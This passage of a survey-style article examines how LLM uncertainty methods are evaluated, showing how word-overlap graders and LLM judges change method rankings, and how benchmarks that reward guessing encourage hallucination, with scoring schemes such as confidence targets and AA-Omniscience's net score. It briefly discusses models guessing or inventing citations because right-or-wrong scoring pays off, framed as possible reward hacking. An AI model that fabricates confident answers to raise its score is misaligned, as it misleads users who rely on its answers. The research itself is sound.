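1. Have the LLM answer questions that have reference answers.
2. Grade each response from 0 to 1 against its reference.
3. Feed each question and response through an LLM, and record its hidden states and the entropy at each token.
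4. Train a separate model to predict the grade from these numbers.

Once trained, the predictor doesn't need a reference answer. The LLM in step 3 doesn't have to be the one that wrote the response, so a developer with black-box access can use a downloadable model instead.

Like APRICOT, such a predictor can catch repeated errors if its training questions resemble the new ones. Liu and colleagues report that their predictors transfer well to new data. But when Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims among those that two models accept, its AUROC fell from 0.82 on familiar datasets to between 0.64 and 0.66 on new ones. P(IK) also did worse on new data.

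Liu and colleagues also describe their approach as an upper limit on what unsupervised methods can achieve. That limit can't hold in general for unfamiliar questions, because the semantic entropy probes, which were trained without correctness labels, beat probes trained on correctness when the dataset changed.

### Uncertainty about the weights

The models in an ensemble, like the one Malinin and Gales used, have different weights and sometimes give different answers. Methods that need less compute make small changes to the weights of a single trained model. Both approaches test how firmly the training data determine an answer, rather than how consistently one model repeats it. The versions should disagree if the data contained little about Australia, but if the data gave Sydney as the capital throughout, they would all repeat that mistake.

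Training several LLMs costs too much for most developers. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (Edeling and Coveney, 2026) proposes a cheaper approximation, but tests it only on two regression problems and a molecule generator with 1.6 million weights. *How Science Works* (Highfield, 2026) notes that the approximation hasn't yet been shown to detect a chatbot's hallucinations.

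### Which errors each signal can catch

The table sorts wrong answers by how stable they are. "Yes" means a signal can respond to the error in principle, though it may miss particular cases.

| Signal | Varies between runs | Changes with the wording | One model's fixed false belief | False belief shared by most models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between samples | Yes | No | No | No |
| Agreement across rewordings | Yes | Yes | No | No |
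| P(True) or stated confidence | Yes | Yes | Only if the model recognises the error when asked | Only if the model recognises the error when asked |
| Comparison with another model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ensemble of retrained models | Yes | Yes | Only if the training data left room for doubt | No |
| Predictor trained on graded answers | Yes | Yes | If it has seen similar errors | If it has seen similar errors |
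| Check against an outside source | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the source is right |

The methods in the last two rows have the best chance of catching false beliefs that most models share, because they use information from outside the models. They are only as good as that information. For example, a predictor trained on wrong grades learns to rate wrong answers as trustworthy.

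## How the choice of grader changes which method appears to work

Wrong grades also distort experiments that compare confidence scores. To calculate a score's AUROC, an experimenter needs every answer labeled as correct or incorrect. Paying people to label thousands of answers is expensive, so the labels usually come from a word-overlap formula or an LLM judge. The test is then partly circular, because a score can get a high AUROC by predicting the grader's mistakes.

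The studies in the earlier sections used different graders. According to an overview by Ielanskyi and colleagues, Malinin and Gales graded translations with BLEU, Kuhn and colleagues graded answers with ROUGE, and Farquhar and colleagues used an LLM judge. The choice of grader may explain part of the difference between their results.

### Why word overlap penalises long answers

ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the response and the reference answer. Dividing its length by the number of words in the response gives the precision P, and dividing by the number of words in the reference gives the recall R. The usual score combines the two:

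F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the reference is "Canberra". The response "Canberra" scores 1, but "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a precision of 1/6 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.29. This correct sentence counts as wrong at the common cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.5, a correct response can have at most three words to pass when the reference is one word. The wrong response "Charles Darwin" scores 0.5 against the reference "Charles Dickens" and passes at both cut-offs.

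Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the standard software for ROUGE-2 returns zero if the response or the reference answer has fewer than two words, and that BLEU's does the same below four words. Most reference answers had fewer than four words, so BLEU gave most responses zero whether or not they were correct.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues compared seven graders with human judgement in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025). They collected four human ratings for each of 450 randomly chosen answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Each range covers a grader's agreement with the four sets of human ratings, which agreed with one another at 0.83 to 0.86.

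| Grader | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|
| AlignScore, a small model trained to compare texts | 0.82–0.87 |
| LLM judge (Qwen2.5-72B) | 0.80–0.85 |
| ROUGE-L recall, cut-off 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 |
| ROUGE-L F1, cut-off 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 |
| ROUGE-L F1, cut-off 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 |
| BERTScore, which compares embeddings | 0.13–0.16 |
| ROUGE-L F1, cut-off 0.5 | 0 |

ROUGE-L F1 did so badly because the prompt had asked for a complete sentence, and F1 penalizes words that aren't in the reference answer. No single cut-off would have fixed this. A cut-off of 0.3 gave a kappa of 0.38 to 0.48 on SimpleQA but less than 0.1 on TriviaQA. ROUGE-L recall avoids the problem because it ignores extra words, but it would also accept "Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra" when the correct answer is Canberra.

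### How a shared bias inflates AUROC

Santilli and colleagues then used the graders to compare eight UQ methods on four datasets, with answers from four models of about 7 billion parameters. Changing only the grader changed the order of the methods. They traced much of this to answer length, which works as follows:

1. The probability of a response falls as the response gets longer, so long answers get low confidence.
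2. ROUGE-L F1 also falls with length, so many long answers count as wrong even when they are right.
3. Low confidence therefore coincides with "wrong" labels, and the AUROC goes up.

Suppose a model gives two one-word answers and two 20-word answers to questions with one-word references, and one answer of each length is right. If every word is one token with probability 0.95, the model's confidence, measured as the product of the token probabilities, is 0.95 for both short answers and 0.36 for both long ones. Confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones here, so its true AUROC is 0.5, with ties counting as half. But ROUGE-L gives the long right answer an F1 of only 0.10, so only the short right answer is graded as correct. Its confidence is higher than that of both long answers and equal to that of the short wrong one, which makes the measured AUROC 2.5/3, or 0.83.

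The data fit this account. Answer length had a rank correlation of −0.9 with response probability and −0.7 with ROUGE-1, but about 0 with the LLM judge's verdicts. Length alone did well as an uncertainty score under most word-overlap and embedding graders but came last under the judges. The length bias also affected trained predictors. Scores from a probe trained on ROUGE labels had a correlation of −0.7 with length, while those from a probe trained on the judge's labels had a correlation of 0.

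*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) lengthened Mistral 7B's answers to Natural Questions by repeating sentences in them. The AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 with one repetition and to 0.964 with four, although the repetitions added no information.

### Random errors and systematic errors

Santilli and colleagues prove that the effect of a grader's errors depends on whether they are related to the confidence score. Let A be the true AUROC, a the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the errors are independent of the score, for right and wrong answers alike, the formula in the proof simplifies to

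measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1)(A − 0.5).

These errors shrink every method's advantage over guessing by the same factor, so the ranking of the methods stays the same as long as a + b is greater than 1 and the test has enough answers.

Grading errors that are related to the confidence score can bias the measured AUROC in either direction. It is too high if the grader is more likely to pass high-confidence answers, whether or not they are correct, and too low if the grader is less likely to pass them. The strength of this relationship differs between scores, so the errors can change how the methods rank. Length is one possible cause, and rare words are another, since they could lower both a response's probability and its overlap with the reference.

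Ielanskyi and colleagues derive a simpler formula for random errors when right and wrong answers are equally common. If the grader flips each label with probability p,

measured AUROC = A(1 − 2p) + p.

A true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 at p = 0.1.

The loss is greater when the model is usually right. Suppose it answers 90% of questions correctly and the grader again flips 10% of labels. The grader then marks 18% of the answers wrong, but half of those answers are correct, so b is only 0.5. With a at 0.99, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.65. Noisy grading could therefore explain part of the weak results reported for strong models in earlier sections, even if the methods work as well on strong models as on weaker ones.

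### What happened under an LLM judge

*The Illusion of Progress* graded the same answers twice, once with ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table shows AUROCs for five of the paper's six methods, using Mistral 7B on Natural Questions. EigenScore measures how far the model's hidden states spread across several answers, and effective rank estimates how many independent directions those states occupy.

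| Method | ROUGE-L | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |

Semantic entropy went from fourth place to first, even though its own AUROC fell by 0.107.

The paper reports a 45.9% drop in perplexity's AUROC, calculated by dividing the fall of 0.268 by the lower score. Dividing by the higher score, as is usual for a decrease, gives 31%. Neither percentage is very informative, because guessing scores 0.5. Perplexity's lead over guessing shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

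Some scores rose when the judge replaced ROUGE. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy went from 0.769 to 0.832 and perplexity from 0.733 to 0.789. ROUGE had apparently understated how well both methods work, as random grading errors would. Averaged over three datasets, semantic entropy scored higher than perplexity on this model under the judge, 0.760 to 0.725. Li and colleagues found the opposite order on the same model under different test conditions, so the grader is only one of the settings that can change a ranking.

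Answer format explains some of the gap between the graders. When the prompt included five example answers, the model's responses looked more like the references. Effective rank's performance for Llama then fell by only 0.03 when the judge replaced ROUGE, compared with 0.13 without examples. The examples helped perplexity less on Mistral, where its performance still fell from 0.806 to 0.645.

To check the judge, three people labelled 200 of Mistral's answers. Agreement with their consensus was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE. These figures exaggerate the difference because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed, and one grader must be wrong about each of those. Suppose the graders disagree on 10% of all answers and the judge is right in 80% of those cases. ROUGE is then right in only 20% of them, but across all answers it is just 6 percentage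 points less accurate than the judge. The random sample that Santilli and colleagues used is better evidence, and it also favours the judge.

### When length is a real clue

Answer length did surprisingly well even under the judge in *The Illusion of Progress*. With example answers in the prompt, the average length of Mistral's ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.694 for EigenScore. For Llama, the standard deviation of the lengths reached 0.751, compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers tended to be longer, perhaps because a model that has made a mistake elaborates on it.

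This seems to contradict Santilli and colleagues, whose length scores ranked last when the judges graded the answers. The prompts may explain the difference, because Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief sentence, so length could vary less with correctness. Refusals may also contribute, since *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as wrong and they are often longer than short factual answers.

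Length can therefore be a useful sign of error in some settings but not others. It is easy to measure, so a score that takes more computation ought to beat it. An experimenter can also calculate AUROC separately among answers of similar length. If a score's advantage disappears there, the score was probably measuring length.

### Picking the grader that suits a method

A researcher can make many methods look better by choosing among several graders and cut-offs. Ielanskyi and colleagues did this deliberately. They counted how often each of 14 methods ranked in the top three across question-answering experiments, first using the average over several LLM judges and then using whichever grader gave that method its best result.

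| Method | Average over judges | Most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised semantic entropy | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| Probability of the greedy answer | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Answer length | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Probability of the least likely token | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |

With a favourable grader, answer length ranked in the top three more than half the time, and the probability of the greedy answer moved ahead of semantic entropy. A team that tries three graders and publishes only the clearest results would produce the same bias without being dishonest. Choosing the grader and cut-off before seeing any results would prevent it.

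### Averaging several judges

As a first remedy, Ielanskyi and colleagues propose using several judges with different underlying models and prompts, calculating an AUROC from each judge's labels, and averaging the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC was as high as 0.04, a 95% margin of about ±0.08. Many published differences between methods are smaller than that. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten added little. Judging all the answers in their experiments cost about $40.

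Averaging the AUROCs from several judges makes the estimate steadier but leaves it biased towards 0.5. If five judges each flip 10% of labels independently, a true AUROC of 0.80 will be measured as 0.74 on average, whether we use one judge or average all five. Taking a majority vote on each answer would raise the measured AUROC to 0.79, because three or more judges would be wrong together less than 1% of the time. Neither method removes mistakes that all the judges share, and the previous section gave reasons to expect some.

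Disagreement between judges also helps identify faulty questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most, and most had obvious problems with their reference answers. One question asks what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are, and the reference answer is "(Wild) at", presumably missing a "c". Another asks which Canadian-born actor played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*, and the accepted answers include several names for the Scottish district of Sutherland. A third asks who became Prime Minister of Canada "in November last year" without giving the year.

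### Tests that need no judge

Some tasks have exact checks. A program either passes its unit tests or doesn't, and a short script can check whether a text follows a rule about its wording. Ielanskyi and colleagues used BigCodeBench for programming and COLLIE for writing that must follow such rules. These checks avoid disputes about whether a paraphrase counts as correct, although unit tests can still miss bugs. Their main drawback is that most questions people ask a chatbot have no exact check.

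In another test, the researchers shuffled some of the words in the passages that accompany questions in CoQA and SQuAD, and checked whether uncertainty rose with the share of words they had moved. This test doesn't require anyone to grade answers, but it assumes that more shuffling makes answers riskier, which may not hold if the relevant sentence stays intact. Length normalisation helped in this test, while the overall ratings suggested that it did harm almost everywhere else. A score that responds well to shuffled text may therefore be a poor guide to factual errors.

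Ielanskyi and colleagues combined their results with Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each combination of model and dataset is a game between two methods, and the one with the better result wins. All methods start at 1,000 points, and a win transfers points from the loser, with more points for an unexpected win. A lead of d points corresponds to a winning chance of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

which is 64% for 100 points and 91% for 400. The system can compare methods that different researchers tested on partly different tasks. But a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.1, and the ratings depend on which tasks the researchers include.

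The way results are summarised can also change which method appears better. Length normalisation looked harmful in the Elo ratings, but semantic entropy under the averaged judges reached the top three in 56% of the question-answering experiments with normalisation and 12.5% without it. No method was best on every task, and simple methods were often competitive, especially outside question answering.

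### How far to trust an LLM judge

For short factual questions with good reference answers, an LLM judge is the best of the cheap graders. In experiments by Santilli and colleagues, it agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another, and its verdicts did not correlate with response length. It also removes the need to choose a cut-off.

However, kappa measures how often a judge disagrees with people, and the effect on a ranking also depends on which answers the judge gets wrong. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model is used as the judge and as part of the scoring method, its errors in the two roles could coincide. For example, a model that accepts a vague answer when judging may also give that answer a high P(True). Stated confidence has a similar problem, because the style or vocabulary that goes with high confidence may also influence the judge. Using a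 judge from another model family should reduce this risk but won't remove it.

Agreement with human raters is also a limited test of the judge in these experiments. Santilli and colleagues told the raters to compare each answer with the reference and to ignore their own knowledge. If the reference is wrong, the judge and four careful raters can all reach the same wrong verdict. The kappa of 0.80 to 0.85 therefore shows that the judge is good at comparing short texts, but not that it can tell whether an answer is true.

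Judges do worse when a good answer needn't resemble the reference. For example, two COLLIE texts can follow the same rule but have entirely different meanings. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, produced a ranking of UQ methods that correlated with the ranking from the exact check. Good essays and advice can also differ widely from a reference, but they have no exact check to show when judges grade them badly.

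Santilli and colleagues recommend validating a judge against human ratings before using it on a new task. A few hundred ratings would be enough to estimate the judge's error rate and to check whether its errors tend to occur on responses with high or low confidence scores. Few studies report how the errors relate to confidence, though this matters more than the error rate for comparing methods.

### Whether the standard test beds agree

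LM-Polygraph, which Fadeeva and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a widely used test bed for comparing methods under the same conditions on question answering, summarising and translation. Its 2023 experiments used ROUGE and BERTScore to grade responses, and Santilli and colleagues suggest that this made response probability rank higher than it should have. A 2025 benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues, also built on LM-Polygraph, used AlignScore, which agreed much better with human judgments.

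Length bias probably explains only part of response probability's good results, though. In the experiments by Ielanskyi and colleagues, the probability of the greedy answer ranked third in how often it placed among the top three methods, even under the averaged judges.

The framework in *The Origins of Stochasticity* tests methods both on direct answers and on answers that follow written reasoning. It has seven measures in three groups:

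- **Ranking:** AUROC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to how common right answers are.
- **Calibration:** the expected calibration error, the largest error in any bin, and the Brier score.
- **Coverage:** the area under the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among the answers kept.

The coverage group adds almost no information. The error rate is 1 minus the accuracy, so the risk-coverage curve is the accuracy-rejection curve upside down. In the results for the Qwen3 models, the areas under the two curves sum to between 99% and 100%. In a stricter sense, coverage means a guarantee, such as that a set of candidate answers contains the right one at least 90% of the time. None of the seven measures tests whether such a guarantee holds.

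Averaging ranks over all seven measures can also place a useless score too high. For Qwen3-4B on the HumanEval programming tasks, a score that uses the highest token probability had an AUROC of 0.50 and a Brier score of 0.25, exactly what a constant confidence of 50% would give. Yet its calibration error was 0.17, better than the eigenvalue score's 0.35 and semantic entropy's 0.39. A developer who wants to catch wrong answers should look separately at the measures of ranking, such as AUROC.

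On direct answers, response probability came second overall, behind the degree and eigenvalue scores. But the results differed greatly between models, as these AUROCs on TriviaQA show.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Response probability | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Eigenvalue score | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Both columns cover the same dataset and methods, but the ranking is almost reversed. P(True) is the best of the four methods on one model and no better than guessing on the other. The same methods are therefore worth trying across the test beds, but no single method is best on all of them. A developer has to repeat the comparison on the model the system will use and the questions it will receive, with a grader that people have checked on those questions.

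## Benchmarks that penalise wrong guesses

A model can also express doubt in its response by declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, of OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that models guess too often because of how developers train and test them. They trace hallucinations, which they define as plausible falsehoods, to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. They argue that popular tests then discourage developers from removing these falsehoods.

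### Why pretraining produces errors

The researchers prove that pretraining produces errors even if every document is true. Their proof turns the text generator into a classifier. Let V be the set of plausible valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, with |V| and |E| the number in each. The classifier labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Its test set is half valid statements and half random false ones. The theorem is

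model's error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often real text and the model's own text exceed the threshold.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, a model has no information about it and gives each date a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, and the classifier labels them all false. The classifier is therefore wrong about the valid half of the test, so its error rate is 0.5, and δ is 0. The theorem then gives the model a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches the error rate of a model that picks a date at random.

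A model could avoid all falsehoods by replying "I don't know" to everything, but it would predict text badly, because people who write about a birthday usually give the date. Its δ would be large, and pretraining pushes δ towards 0. Later training doesn't have to preserve this calibration, so the researchers conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear only once. The reasoning is the same as in the small-sample correction to semantic entropy. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts 2/|E| and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from this minimum, where N is the number of training examples. With δ = 0, the minimum in this example is 18.9% for a billion training examples and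 7.7% for a million.

Errors also arise when a model is badly suited to a task. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. LLMs process tokens instead of letters, which makes counting letters awkward. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out first and counted reliably.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards a guess

Post-training reduces these errors, but most tests give developers a reason to keep some of the guessing. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, an answer with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while abstaining scores 0. Even a randomly guessed birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

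SimpleQA, a 2024 set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows the effect because its grader separates wrong answers from abstentions. OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The last column can be calculated from the others.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Right among answers given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 46 |
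| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 |

On accuracy, o4-mini wins by two points. But someone who received an answer from GPT-5-thinking-mini had almost twice the chance of it being right.

The researchers examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 to find out how common this kind of scoring is. Nine of them, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, where an LLM judge rates responses to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, the judge gives 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response that may contain hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly false answer.

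The survey covers only ten benchmarks, and some less prominent tests do reward abstention. For example, one test of social bias contains many questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell. Famous benchmarks still suit the argument, because it is about the scores developers compete on. But the survey can't show how strongly those scores influence training.

### Stating the penalty in the question

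The researchers propose adding a confidence target t to each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The average score for an answer with probability p of being right is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t.

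At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with a 90% chance of being right scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 on average, and one with a 60% chance scores −0.6. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining are equally good. The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for this target, which must be an error, because a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67%.

The best choice for the same answer changes with the target. The table uses an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

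| Target t | Penalty for a mistake | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.2 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.0 | Abstain |

Several Indian entrance exams penalise wrong answers or have done so in the past, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also suggests stating the penalty in the prompt, and doing so in mainstream benchmarks instead of separate hallucination tests. If the penalty isn't stated, the ranking of models depends on its size, because a small penalty favours models that guess more often and a large one favours models that abstain more often. Stating the penalty means that one model can do best at every penalty size by adjusting how often it answers.

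The researchers call this ability behavioural calibration. It is harder to fake than ordinary calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always has 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated. But at t = 0.5 it answers everything and averages 0.2, and at t = 0.75 it declines everything and scores 0. A model that answered the same 60% correctly and declined the rest would average 0.6 at both targets.

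### What models did when they knew the penalty

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the proposal on SimpleQA with four models. They scored each model with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Each cell shows the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

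| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the developer would accept it, even if the prompt doesn't mention the penalty. Stating the penalty in the prompt also raised the models' scores without the safeguard. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

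Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard helped when the stated penalty was zero. That result is less informative because the safeguard worked differently at zero: the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained.

Even with the instructions, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. A model that overestimates its chance of being right will answer too often even if it follows the rule exactly. Like other agreement checks, the safeguard misses confident errors.

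A smaller experiment shows how much guessing can raise an accuracy score. When the prompt stated no rule, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and declined 63.2%, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and declined 2.6%. When the prompt told the models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% and got 21.8% right, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose by 5.8 points, but its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

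Models seem to have some of the information they need to abstain well. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o's confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities, predicted when it would abstain even though the prompt gave no threshold. Confidence had about ten times the effect of other predictors, such as question difficulty.

Training a model to follow different targets has been harder. Earlier attempts produced models that failed to distinguish one target from another, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports the first success with a single LLM. Its goal is for the answers a model gives to be right at least as often as the target requires. This is looser than the 2025 rule. For example, two answers with a 95% and a 60% chance of being right average 77.5%, so together they meet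 a 75% target, but the 2025 rule would withhold the 60% answer.

### Objections to the incentive argument

Better models could make fewer mistakes because they know more or because they guess less. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 analysis names both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but doesn't separate their effects experimentally. The GPT-5-mini result partly separates them, since the same model with the same knowledge made far more errors when the prompt encouraged guessing. It doesn't show that benchmark scores taught o4-mini to guess. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

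Invented references don't fit easily with the claim about rare facts. Authors list their publications on web pages, CVs and publication servers, so most titles should appear in the training data more than once. Yet models have been notorious for making titles up. Kalai and colleagues reply that their theorem gives only a minimum error rate, and that a neural network may store titles less well than a database does.

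They also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence target. A model that takes account of a stated penalty on a test may still guess when someone asks an ordinary question. The three categories of right, wrong and abstained also cannot represent a hedged answer such as "probably 1998", or show that a wrong capacity limit for a lift is more serious than a wrong acronym.

### How AA-Omniscience works

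Prominent evaluations have begun to penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which used a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, also penalises wrong answers in AA-Omniscience, a benchmark it launched in November 2025. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the company added AA-Omniscience to version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, a combined ranking of models, and dropped the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in version 5.0.1. This comes close to the 2025 paper's proposal to include such penalties in headline rankings.

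*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed any that were ambiguous, too easy or dependent on a particular document. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020, and it removed a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified.

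Models answer without web search or other tools. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labels each response correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. With c, p, i and a as the numbers in those four categories, the main score is

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

A right answer counts +1, a wrong one −1 and anything else 0. The result runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. The formula follows a suggestion in SimpleQA to subtract a penalty for each mistake. In the notation of confidence targets, a penalty of 1 means t/(1 − t) = 1, so t = 0.5. Answering therefore raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% sure.

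The prompt doesn't include this. It states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but a model with 60% confidence can't tell from that whether to answer. If it declines, it forgoes an average of 0.2 points on each such question. Grading also involves some fine distinctions. If the reference answer for the heating value of coal coke is 24.8, then "25" is partially correct and loses no points. But under the judge's instructions, "1.5" is incorrect when the reference is version "1.5.0" of a software library.

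Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), argues for penalising wrong answers only in tests of factual knowledge, because failed attempts can be useful in other work, such as coding new features. This is a fair objection to applying the same penalty to SWE-bench, because a programmer can run the tests on a failed patch and discard it, while a reader may have no quick way to check a date.

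### From launch to version 1.1

At launch, 33 of the 36 models in the paper were wrong at least as often as they were right. Only Claude 4.1 Opus (4.8), GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 had net scores above zero. Some accounts list four exceptions because Artificial Analysis soon added Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that it scored 13, which brought the total to four positive scores among 40 models.

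Besides the net score, the benchmark reports accuracy and a hallucination rate, defined as

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't get right, rather than the share of its answers that are wrong, as the name might suggest. The table combines published accuracies and hallucination rates with figures derived from them. For Claude 4.1 Opus, the share of wrong answers is calculated from its accuracy and net score.

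| Model | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong, out of all questions (%) | Right, out of right and wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53 | 88 | 41 | 56 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 81 | 49 | 44 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 48 | 31 | 54 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 26 | 22 | 42 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, but the answers it gave were no more reliable. It got fewer questions right and declined more often. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest hallucination rate of the four models, but its answers were the most reliable because it got more than half of the questions right.

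Scores have risen sharply since then. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from launch. But the change lowered most models' scores, so it can't explain the improvement. There is also little sign that developers trained their models on the public tenth of the questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

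Fable 5.2, the best model on the benchmark, got about 12% of the questions wrong (its 79% accuracy minus its net score of 67). It declined or only partly answered another 9%. So of the 21% it didn't answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to about 57% (12/21). This is its hallucination rate, and rounding in the published figures means it could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. The same calculation for Claude 4.1 Opus gives 49%, compared with a published rate of 48%.

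Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2, run at three different settings, took the top three places for net score. The third-place score was 64, so Carbon scored at most 64. Given its 4% hallucination rate, Carbon's accuracy was therefore at most about 65%, and it declined or only partly answered at least a third of the questions.

Which of the two is better depends on how bad a mistake is. Suppose Carbon got 60% right, which would mean it got 1.6% wrong. The table shows how the models would compare if a wrong answer lost more than 1 point.

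| Penalty for a mistake | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon (assuming 60% right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 58 |
| 3 | 43 | 55 |
| 9 | −29 | 46 |

The comparison is a little unfair to Fable 5.2, which might have declined to answer more often if the prompt had stated a penalty of 9. Stating a target in the prompt is meant to remove this uncertainty.

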